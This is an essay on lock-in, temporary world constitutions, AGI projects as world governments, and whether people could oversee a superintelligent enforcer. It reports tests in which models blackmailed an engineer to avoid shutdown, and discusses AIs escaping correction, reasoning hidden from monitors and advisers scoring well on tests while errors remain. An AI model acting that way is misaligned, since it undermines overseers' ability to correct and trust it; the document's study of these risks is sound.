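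A month is very little time for that agenda. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, the San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish a text of about 9,000 words, even though the great powers had already agreed on its main features. American officials had a draft with all the basics by December 1943.

MacAskill also expects much of the work to be done before his convention meets. This would help the delegates finish on time, but it would give great influence to whoever wrote the drafts. If the drafts classed digital minds as equipment, a delegate who disagreed would have a few weeks to persuade the others. Under a one-year constitution, she could at least try again the following year.

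### Lock-in escape velocity

Short terms can also lead to permanent rule. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who will very probably hold power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need to plan all this at the start. Similarly, the world might commit to a few minimal norms that lead, step by step, to a much fuller set. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to hold power forever.

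How long such a regime lasts depends on how quickly it becomes safer. If it has a 10 percent chance of falling in every term, it survives ten terms with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and it will certainly fall eventually. If that chance halves each term, the probability that it survives forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which comes to about 81 percent. The table adds a case in between. (All these figures are illustrations, not MacAskill's.)

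| Chance of falling in each successive term | Survives ten terms | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same: 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 35% | 0% |
| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 74% | 0% |
| Halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the regime becomes safer every term, but not quickly enough to last forever. A regime can last forever only if its chances of falling in each term add up to a finite total over all future terms. That total is 20 percent when the chances halve each term. In the middle row, it grows without limit, but so slowly that the regime would still have about a 24 percent chance of surviving a million terms.

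Longer terms help the rulers too. Ten terms that start at ten years and double each time add up to 10,230 years. Even with a constant 10 percent risk of ending in each term, the regime would have a 35 percent chance of lasting that long.

The same arithmetic applies to people who want to keep their options open. If each renewal of a temporary constitution carries a 10 percent chance that somebody makes it permanent, the chance that it stays temporary through ten renewals is 35 percent. To keep renewing it indefinitely, they would have to make a permanent takeover less and less likely each time. In practice, they would have to entrench the rule that all other rules expire.

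### Whether a renewal means reflection or entrenchment

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts says that a series of ever longer constitutions, first for a month and then for a year, describes a world gradually sliding into lock-in. Such a world need not be deliberating more, since people may vote to extend a constitution because they want more time to think or because they want to stay in power, and the vote looks the same either way.

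Watts also doubts that the two processes are alike. Rulers who want power go on wanting it, and power helps them get more, so it is easy to see why their terms would lengthen. It is less clear why a month of deliberation should lead to a year of it, since delegates may change what they want as they deliberate. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will show people how much more they need, but a month of tense bargaining might equally convince them that they had thought enough.

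Another commenter, OscarD, worries that people who want rapid AI progress may see a one-month pause as the first step towards an indefinite one, and that discussing extensions more openly may make it harder to build a coalition for the first month. OscarD does not want to hide the idea, and there is a good reason not to, since leaders who planned to entrench themselves would also hide their plans for extensions.

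Much depends on what happens if the members cannot agree on a renewal. If the old constitution stays in force, anyone who benefits from it can keep it in place by stalling. If it lapses, the world may return to an arms race, and the country most confident of winning can dictate terms. It also matters who votes on renewal. Goertzel's AI Nanny was supposed to give up power within 200 years, but nobody else could force it to. A one-year constitution would have the same weakness if the enforcer's own leaders decided every extension.

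### An AGI project as an interim world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how the first project to build AGI could become a temporary world government by default, without a convention. The project's board would decide which instructions the AI follows. If AI progress accelerated enough, the project might soon automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other power without bloodshed and stop anyone from developing a rival. The project would then be a singleton, and its board would decide whether it was liberal.

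They favour a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed votes, a time limit and assurances to countries outside it. They prefer governments to companies because nobody has designed or tested corporate boards for political power, and several governments to one because a single leader might turn autocratic.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. If each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would all have to take part, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

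That result holds only if the four chances are independent. If there were a 5 percent chance of a shared crisis that pushed every member towards autocracy, the total risk would be at least 5 percent, however many countries joined. In a comment, Ebenezer Dukakis argues that citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. They might therefore vote in national elections with the aim of controlling the project, which would create one global contest with a single point of failure.

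The model also assumes that the leaders need one another's agreement. In the draft treaty that MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the US holds 52 percent of the votes and can decide most questions alone. For those questions, the model gives a risk of 20 percent.

Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. To help enforce this rule, MacAskill suggests dividing the encrypted AI models among the founders and giving all their governments access to switches that shut down the data centres. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the US might plausibly refuse the switches.

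These safeguards work better against a sudden abuse than against an error already in place. If the AI's goals gave no weight to digital minds, changing those goals would be a major decision. The US could block the change alone, since the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block it.

The time limit should make such errors easier to correct. MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The draft treaty calls for a definitive agreement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

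They propose fixing the votes because populations could soon grow extremely fast, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot carers. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take control. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the US, making the US less likely to join.

Fixed shares avoid both problems but become less fair as populations change. If one member's population grew tenfold while its vote share stayed the same, each citizen would have a tenth of their former influence. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension and see the difficulty of the design as another reason to keep it temporary.

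With fixed votes, a country that let a billion digital minds vote would not gain a larger share in the project, so those minds would have little say in it. But other members would also have less reason to fear their becoming citizens, because no country could seize the project by copying voters.

Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, a frightened rival might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. Under the draft treaty, countries that stop training the most advanced models get cheap access to AI, the right to trade in AI products and a share of the equity. The promises would still be hard to believe, because the project might soon be able to disarm the countries that received them.

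### Who is left out

The proposed founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have less than a tenth of the world's people. China could join later, but MacAskill assumes that the US would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. In Forethought's outline of the project, he calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to control by a single nation.

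Forethought's note on world government gives further reasons for leaving countries out. The US might build AGI alone if cooperating meant accepting a global democracy. Expanding representation from hundreds of millions of people to 8 billion multiplies the number represented by only about ten, compared with 100 million when going from one ruler to 100 million citizens. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part.

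However, counting people is a poor way to measure moral variety. The founders are rich countries with close ties, so adding India, Nigeria and Brazil might bring in more disagreement than a head count would indicate. The survey points to a real danger, but 31 percent is hardly reassuring for a coalition meant to prevent autocracy.

MacAskill and Hadshar also observe that most beings who matter morally would have no representation under either arrangement, because they are animals, digital minds or not yet born. They conclude that including more countries would gain little. The same fact is at least as good a reason to look for ways to represent those beings. The planned renegotiation would be an opportunity to do that, if one of the participating governments wanted to raise it.

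They hold these views weakly. They argue only that the chance of an accidental world government makes such features more desirable, not that the features are best overall. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says Forethought does not currently plan to pursue this research further. MacAskill has also become more hesitant, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI progress will accelerate less. When Wiblin asked how a US-led monopoly fits with his fear of concentrated power, he agreed there is "a huge tension". His defence is that, in a world where such a coalition formed, the alternative would probably have been an American project with no partners.

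### Two treaties that promised revision

Members of an interim project might promise to renegotiate and then not do it. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Its 1964 treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), was explicitly temporary. It required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and to include all shades of opinion. The US then had to call a conference within three months, and governments aimed to have a new agreement in force by 1970.

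Intelsat's members adopted a new agreement as promised, but three years late. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that talks opened in February 1969, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. The US had started with about 60 percent of the votes, under rules that kept its share above half. The new agreement capped that share at 40 percent, and the American company that managed the network lost that role.

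The US accepted this because it wanted a network quickly and cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite. It also expected its technological lead to shrink. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, and this was easier because the treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it. But the US needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and any member could leave with three months' notice.

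An AGI project might reverse these conditions. Forethought's report acknowledges that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. Five years after AGI, a country that controlled superintelligence might no longer need its partners' cooperation, and a partner that left to build its own AI would lose the project's benefits.

The founders of the United Nations also promised a review of its Charter, but it never took place. In 1945, many states resented the veto that the Charter gave to the five permanent members of the Security Council. Finkelstein (1955) traces a provision in Article 109 to their fear that the great powers would dominate the organisation. If no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly, with the votes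 of any seven Security Council members, could then call the conference.

In the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the 1955 session, officials supported a Charter review conference in principle but wanted to leave the date open, and they ruled out 1956 because it was an election year. They expected the Soviet bloc to oppose the conference outright, while Britain and France strongly opposed making a decision at that time. Other governments doubted that a conference could achieve much, since every permanent member had to ratify any amendment. The conference has still not been held, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*.

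Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* points out that the permanent members cannot veto the Charter review. But their power to reject its results was enough to make it look pointless. The Charter has changed a little, for example when the number of rotating seats on the Security Council rose from six to ten, but the veto has survived.

Campaigners are trying to revive the promise. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that former heads of state and government called in June 2026 for a review conference. Under the timetable in the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, the General Assembly would approve a conference in 2027, and it would open in 2030, 75 years after the original date.

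Better drafting explains part of the difference. Intelsat's treaty required a particular committee and a particular government to take specific steps by set deadlines, while Article 109 only put a proposal on an agenda and made it easier to pass. But Intelsat's strongest member also needed the others, whereas the permanent members of the Security Council could keep their privileges by doing nothing. Even Intelsat's successful revision offers little hope to digital workers, because it gave more power to governments that already had something to bargain with.

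### Bargains that cannot wait

An expiring constitution lets people postpone final decisions until they know more. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, writing as finm, replies that some good agreements become impossible once people know more. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from lightning insurance, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house.

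The US and China may be in a similar position while neither knows who will win the AI race. Suppose the winner will take all 100 units of the world's future resources, and each country values resources by their square root, so extra units matter less and less. At even odds, the gamble is worth half of √100, or 5, to each country. A guaranteed 25 units is worth the same, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 25. If one country becomes 90 percent likely to win, it will refuse anything below 81 units, while its rival will settle for just over 1. Once one country is certain to win, it has nothing to gain from a deal.

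Moorhouse describes similar bargains about other unknowns. If nobody knows how rich the world will become, a party that can tolerate risk could insure one that cannot. People could also trade over moral questions. Someone who mainly wants resources if a certain moral view turns out to be correct could accept less influence if it is wrong in exchange for more if it is right. An AI that both sides trust would be the judge. Moorhouse argues that a deal between major powers could leave the future more diverse than if one of them took everything. It would then preserve some of the outside comparison that a singleton lacks.

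But an early bargain protects people only if it lasts. A division of resources would be worthless if the winner could reopen it at the next annual renewal, like an insurance policy that the insurer could renegotiate after lightning struck. Founders who wanted both a temporary constitution and an early bargain would have to exempt the bargain from expiry.

Moorhouse accepts that people may make commitments before they are wise enough to, and suggests requiring them to show that they understand the deal, capping the share of future resources they may stake, and voiding deals that were clearly mistaken when they were made. Proof of understanding could matter a great deal between governments. A commenter on Forethought's convention plan warned that some countries might make large concessions because they never expect to have to honor them.

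Other commenters would change the deal itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people to interpret them fairly later. This would make mistakes easier to fix, but by then the interpreters might answer to whoever had won. OscarD would have the US and China jointly build one superintelligence that gave weight to both countries' values and enforced the bargain. It would very probably be a singleton. Michael Dickens replies that countries able to cooperate that closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that they can do it safely.

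Moorhouse argues mainly that such deals improve each party's prospects by its own standards and hurt nobody else. Under a "humans only" charter, however, the digital workers would be among the resources that the two powers divided. When philosophers found the argument for freeing them decades later, the clause about misconceived deals would not help, because the mistake had not been clear when the deal was made. Freeing all the workers would then require both powers to consent, or one to break the agreement that kept the peace between them.

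## Constitutions enforced by AI for the very long term

MacAskill's temporary constitutions lapse unless people keep renewing them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the opposite extreme. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

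No human institution has come close to enforcing a constitution for the very long term. Founders die, later officials interpret the founding text differently or put their own interests first, and eventually somebody rebels or invades. AI could weaken all of these causes of change.

### How an AI could preserve a constitution

A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors meant. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments", for example, does not list the punishments it forbids. Founders with AGI could preserve much more of their meaning by training an AI until it understood the constitution as they did or, if the technology existed, by keeping emulations of their own brains to consult.

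Either would be a digital file, which computers can copy exactly. Files decay, but computers can compare several copies and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a single digit has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with eleven, about once in two billion checks. Keeping the copies far apart would protect them from fire and sabotage.

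Learning is a bigger threat than decay, because the AIs that enforce the constitution have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn may alter their goals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill proposes reloading the stored original. This would reveal any drift, and the constitution's keepers could then replace the altered version.

The original could also rule on cases that the founders never imagined. Suppose the charter bans armed attack, and one country starts diverting another's rainfall. Human judges would have to guess what the founders would have thought, but the keepers could ask the original. It would first need to learn about weather control and several centuries of politics. Whoever taught it could slant the lesson, and a copy that had learned so much would no longer be quite the same as the original. The keepers could limit this drift by briefing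 a fresh copy for each case and deleting it afterwards, although the deletions would be troubling if digital minds matter morally.

The constitution also needs a means of enforcement. In MacAskill's version, the constitutional AI might run the country itself, or every military and police AI could obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and refer disputes to the constitutional AI. MacAskill expects few surprises to upset such a regime, because a society that had discovered nearly everything would face no disruptive new inventions.

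### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and his colleagues describe what would be possible, and their argument depends on a dominant institution. They suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A rival with comparable forces might destroy every copy of the constitution, however carefully the keepers had stored them. According to *what is lock in*, Riedel had earlier made the same connection by defining lock-in as an AGI singleton with values that do not change over time.

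MacAskill relaxes this assumption. A single country could use AI to enforce a constitution within its own borders, and the arrangement could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AIs enforced on both sides. Each would have to verify that every military and police AI in the other country was loyal to the treaty, which would require inspectors to understand an AI's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and that both sides might want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones. Drexler's security agreement would be easier to correct if countries could withdraw from it, but a treaty enforced by AI could prevent them from withdrawing.

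Even founders who aren't power-hungry may want a constitution this durable because, as MacAskill notes, leaving their values unprotected can look reckless. A liberal founder may fear a future fascist takeover, just as a fascist may fear liberal democracy.

### Whether written principles shape AI conduct today

The mechanism starts with an AI that understands a constitution and aims to enforce it. AI companies already train models on written principles, so there is some evidence about how well this works.

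In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and with the constitution that states how Claude should behave. They tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

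They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice in line with the constitution. These conversations were much less like the test, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger, which had lowered the rate to about 1 percent. They also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

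The wording of the principles matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values.

These results suggest that written principles can influence an AI in unfamiliar situations, especially when it also learns the reasons for them. But they fall far short of the reliability an eternal enforcer would need. A machine that broke its constitution in 1 percent of hard cases would break it many times over a million years. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between the beliefs a model attributes to Claude and those it attributes to itself, and they accept that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions.

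Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on cases similar to the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those cases.

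Teaching an AI the reasons for a charter's rules could also have an effect that the founders did not intend. Suppose the charter in the test case protects only humans, and explains that it does so because humans can suffer and make plans. An AI that had learned this reason might extend the protection to digital minds. This would correct the founders' mistake, but through the AI's judgement rather than public debate. A keeper who compared the AI with its original version might call the change drift and reverse it.

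### Preserving a procedure instead of fixed values

The same system could preserve a way of changing values. The values that MacAskill says could persist include any that specify how they should be reflected on and changed. Founders could therefore tell the AI to protect free debate, hold a vote every 20 years and carry out the result. The stored original AI would then check whether its successors still obeyed the votes, not whether society still agreed with the founders.

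For a liberal singleton, the most attractive use of AI is enforcing the results of votes. Politicians who lose a vote may refuse to leave, and courts may be afraid to remove them. An AI built to follow the constitution would carry out the result even if the vote was to dismantle the AI itself.

But choosing a procedure also requires value judgments about who votes, what counts as free debate, and whether a person who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes. In the test case, the founders would give the vote to "every adult human", so the AI enforcing that rule would exclude digital minds from any vote on whether to include them.

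People could also lose the ability to use the procedure even if it survived. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs. A religious believer might choose to be so certain that no evidence could change their mind, and other people might face social pressure to make their hatred of unpopular views permanent. He also discusses the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and newer ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people live forever or design children who share their opinions.

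An AI could hold 50,000 free votes over a million years and get the same answer every time. To prevent this, the charter would have to restrict what people do to their own minds and to their children's. This might be wise, but it would be far more intrusive than a ban on war.

### The amendment problem

Founders also have to decide whether the procedure can change the freedoms it depends on. If it can, a majority can vote to abolish free speech, and people who disagree may never get the chance to argue for bringing it back. Otherwise, any error in these protections will last as long as the enforcer.

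Germany has experienced the first danger and tried to guard against it. The Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed a two-thirds majority in parliament to change almost anything in it. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution.

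West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contains an "eternity clause", Article 79(3). Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, but no amendment may affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The clause also protects the country's division into states and the states' role in making laws.

Some rules in Germany's Basic Law are entrenched in the strongest way, but living people interpret them. In 1957, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime. Parliament later repealed the law and in 2017 annulled convictions under it. German society had changed in the meantime without any change to the Basic Law's sentence about human dignity. If the court had consulted stored copies of the founders, as MacAskill's mechanism allows, it might still interpret that sentence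 as they did in 1949.

Germans have other ways to escape the eternity clause. Article 146 allows the people to freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers dispute whether it would have to respect the principles the clause protects. A determined population could also start again without legal permission, because there is no separate army to enforce the clause. An AI enforcing such a clause would have an army that it could use to stop them.

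Founders might copy the German clause but treat it as a minimum, so people could easily add protections but never remove them. This would help in the test case, because the Basic Law refers to the dignity of humans, and giving digital minds the same standing would presumably not reduce it. But their owners would say that the reform removed a protection for their property, and someone would have to decide whether they were right.

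An unamendable clause also protects people better from a majority than from someone who gains control of the AI that enforces it. That person could, without winning a vote or changing the text, have the AI rule that free speech had never covered criticism of the enforcer.

### A rule that governs its own amendment

A further problem is that people may want to amend the rule for making amendments. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross examined this in 1969. Section 88 of the Danish constitution requires two parliaments to approve an amendment, with an election between them, and then a referendum in which at least 40 percent of the electorate must vote in favour.

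Suppose the Danes use this procedure to replace Section 88 with a rule that lets a simple majority in parliament amend the constitution. The new rule gets its authority from Section 88. But Section 88 allows amendments only by the longer procedure, so the new rule contradicts it. Ross thought that a rule could not logically authorise its own contradiction. He concluded that there must be a deeper rule that nobody can amend: obey the authority that Section 88 sets up until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

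The philosopher Peter Suber disagreed in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He argued that legal systems do change their own amendment rules, and that the changes are lawful because people accept them, even if logicians object. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules begin as "immutable", but the players can vote unanimously to make one mutable and then amend it in the ordinary way. The German eternity clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Read literally, it might similarly allow lawmakers to repeal the clause first and the protection of human dignity second, though most German lawyers think this would be illegal.

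People can leave such a puzzle unsolved until a case comes up, but an AI enforcer would need instructions in advance on which rule to obey. Suppose it learned Section 88 as a fixed goal, and the Danes later replaced that section lawfully. At the next check, the keepers would reload the original AI, which would find that the working version now followed a different rule. The original would treat the reform as drift, and the reform would be undone.

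Founders could avoid this by giving the machine Ross's deeper rule, so that it followed whatever procedure the last valid amendment had set up. Reforms would then survive, but if a dictator won one valid amendment that named him as the new authority, the machine would enforce his decisions just as it had enforced the voters'. A long delay before such an amendment took effect would give people time to repeal it. Denmark's second parliamentary vote serves a similar purpose, but no delay helps if the same faction can keep winning.

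### Rost's six conditions

An amendment procedure is useful only if the enforcer obeys it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could govern a machine whose abilities far exceeded theirs. He imagines an AI with a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties. National and local governments keep all other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI and must periodically renew its authority. He also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

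This is close to a liberal singleton if the task is keeping the peace. Rost tests it against six conditions, and a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Where superintelligence causes trouble | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | No human may be able to follow the reasoning | Structural failure that needs new theory |
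| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and penalise | Overseers cannot evaluate the answers | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | The AI could overcome the controls | Depends on technical progress, but disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | The gap in ability is itself a source of power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
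| Subsidiarity | The AI acts only where lower levels cannot | It does almost everything better, so its role grows | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Society can cope if the AI fails | Everything depends on one machine | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would persist however people built the system.

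Subsidiarity, the principle of leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them, explains how a short list of tasks might grow without any abuse. Legislatures impressed by the AI's work could vote to give it more tasks. In a pandemic or financial crisis, it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the intervention worked. Problems also overlap, so an AI responsible for peace could have good reasons to manage food supplies. Rost thinks independent reviewers could enforce the limits of its mandate. To avoid a single point of failure, he suggests using several AIs that check one another.

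Corrigibility is harder to classify. Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, an official given emergency powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, the most famous example, resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But he cared what the people around him thought, and they could have punished him for staying on.

A superintelligence might accept correction because it valued doing so, but ensuring that it does would require solving the alignment problem. Engineers might build controls that no machine could evade, though nobody has shown how. A machine too weak to escape would be safe, but it would not be the superintelligence Rost is discussing. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it. It would then remain correctable only as long as it kept reaching that conclusion.

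Kutasov and colleagues offer a small example of what builders of an AI enforcer might aim for. They produced some of their best test-like training examples by telling a model to argue loudly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. They then removed the instruction and trained another model on the answers. An enforcer with that disposition could point out an error in its charter without trying to fix it on its own.

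Rost's most useful finding is that checks that normally make up for each other's weaknesses may begin to fail together under a superintelligence. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. With a superintelligence, citizens must understand its reasons, legislators must judge its answers, and courts must recognise when it has exceeded its powers. All three depend on people's ability to evaluate the machine. If people lose that ability, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken at the same time, even if committees and courts continue to meet.

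A critic could object that Rost's argument is circular, because he defines the machine as beyond human understanding and then concludes that humans cannot understand it. He replies that he has not rigged his conditions, since they give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the conditions are reasonable tests, but the harshest verdicts still depend heavily on his description of the machine. He distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools could reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. He accepts that if superintelligent reasoning is only hidden, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

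### Freedom as non-domination

The other failure that Rost thinks needs new theory concerns the republican idea of freedom. As the philosopher Philip Pettit develops this idea, people are unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. She may do as she likes, but only because he allows it, and he could change his mind at any time.

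On this view, even a benevolent enforcer that rarely acts, or that people hardly notice, dominates the people it protects unless they control it. If Yudkowsky's Sysop left a woman alone for her whole life, she would still live at its mercy.

In Pettit's view, a state can tax and arrest people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. Republics can therefore reduce domination by limiting an official's mandate or replacing the official. Rost argues that these remedies fail when domination comes from a difference in ability, because a new mandate or committee would leave that difference in place.

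If people can no longer amend the goals of an AI that enforces a constitution, they live under the control of the founders who chose those goals. The founders may have been dead for thousands of years, and the people living under the AI have no share in that control. That is true even if, as a defender might say, the AI has no arbitrary power of its own because its goals determine what it will do. An enforcer that reliably obeyed amendments would come much closer to Pettit's standard, at least for everyone with a vote.

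Another reply is that people also live at someone's mercy without an enforcer, as the citizens of a small country next to a nuclear power do. They might sensibly prefer a distant machine with published rules to a neighbour with unpredictable leaders, but on Pettit's account they would still be dominated, though more mildly.

In the test case, abolitionists would say that a kind owner is not enough, because a digital worker should not have to depend on anyone's kindness. Humans who accepted this argument would have to acknowledge that they depended on the enforcer in a similar way.

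### Whether overseers need comparable minds

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Oversight does not always require comparable minds. Someone who could never factor a 200-digit number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them, and passengers can judge an airline without knowing how to fly.

Rost considers a version of this reply from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, citizens need to judge only the authority's results. Rost objects that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and that it might also influence the statistics people use to judge it.

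This objection is weaker for a machine that only keeps the peace, because people can see whether a war has started. Rost himself suggests limiting the AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. But checking outcomes is a poor way to find mistaken values, because people judge outcomes by the values they already hold. If nearly everyone thought of digital minds as tools, they would consider an enforcer successful if it returned every runaway digital mind to its owner.

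AI advisers might supply the understanding that people lack. Rost himself notes that legislators oversee central banks with the help of staff economists. The legislature as a whole can understand monetary policy even if most of its members cannot. Citizens with capable AI advisers might be able to understand a superintelligence in the same way.

AIs already do some of this work on less capable systems. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude audits other models for bad behaviour and reads most of the transcripts that human researchers used to read. It also argues that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as capable as a human can too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved models' scores on all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including privacy violations,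 without making the models less capable.

Those fixes depended on tests that people had already written. Anthropic says measuring successful alignment research is far harder than measuring common failures. A value error that nobody has recognised will have no test, so an adviser could make the enforcer score perfectly without correcting the error.

People would also need a reason to trust the advisers. Rost notes that weaker overseers can partly supervise stronger models, so one possibility is a chain in which each AI checks another that is slightly more capable, with humans checking the weakest. But small losses add up. If each of ten links passed on an accurate account 95 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, an accurate account would reach the humans only about 60 percent of the time. (This is an illustration, not an estimate.)

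Newer models may also be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. Advisers would need such methods too, because an enforcer's explanation of a decision might leave out how it reached that decision.

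An adviser might need to be nearly as intelligent as the enforcer to judge it. Neyman's peacekeeping machine would stop anyone from building a rival of comparable power, so it might forbid the advisers people need to oversee it. Founders could write an exception for machines that have intelligence but no weapons or robots. The enforcer would still have some reason to treat these machines as rivals, since a superintelligence that could talk to people might soon acquire both.

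Even excellent advisers would only help people understand the enforcer, not control it. If they showed that the enforcer was misreading its charter, it would still have to accept the correction. People might also become so dependent on the advisers that whoever trained the advisers held the power. Rival advisers from independent groups would help only if they had different blind spots, as with Drexler's competing AI systems.

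In the test case, the advisers would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be digital minds judging whether digital minds deserve rights. Many humans would discount their opinion, as slave societies discounted the testimony of the enslaved. Developers could train the advisers to deny having any interests, but the advisers would then be repeating what they were taught.

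## Goldstein and Salib's alternative: markets and democracy without a dominant power

If people cannot be sure of overseeing a superintelligent enforcer, they could try to do without one. Goldstein and Salib argue that familiar liberal institutions, meaning markets and the democratic governments that correct market failures, are more likely to lead to a good future than a new governing structure. Laws and voting systems might have to change radically to include AIs and settlements in space, but people would change them by the usual methods. In an interview with Forethought, they presented their view as a "null hypothesis", a starting assumption that others should have to argue against.

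Goldstein and Salib compare people who fear for the far future with Karl Marx. Marx noticed real dangers in early industry, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, and predicted a crisis. He did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. The comparison is encouraging, but workers in Marx's time could strike because factories could not run without them. If machines replaced all workers, people would have to rely much more on their votes.

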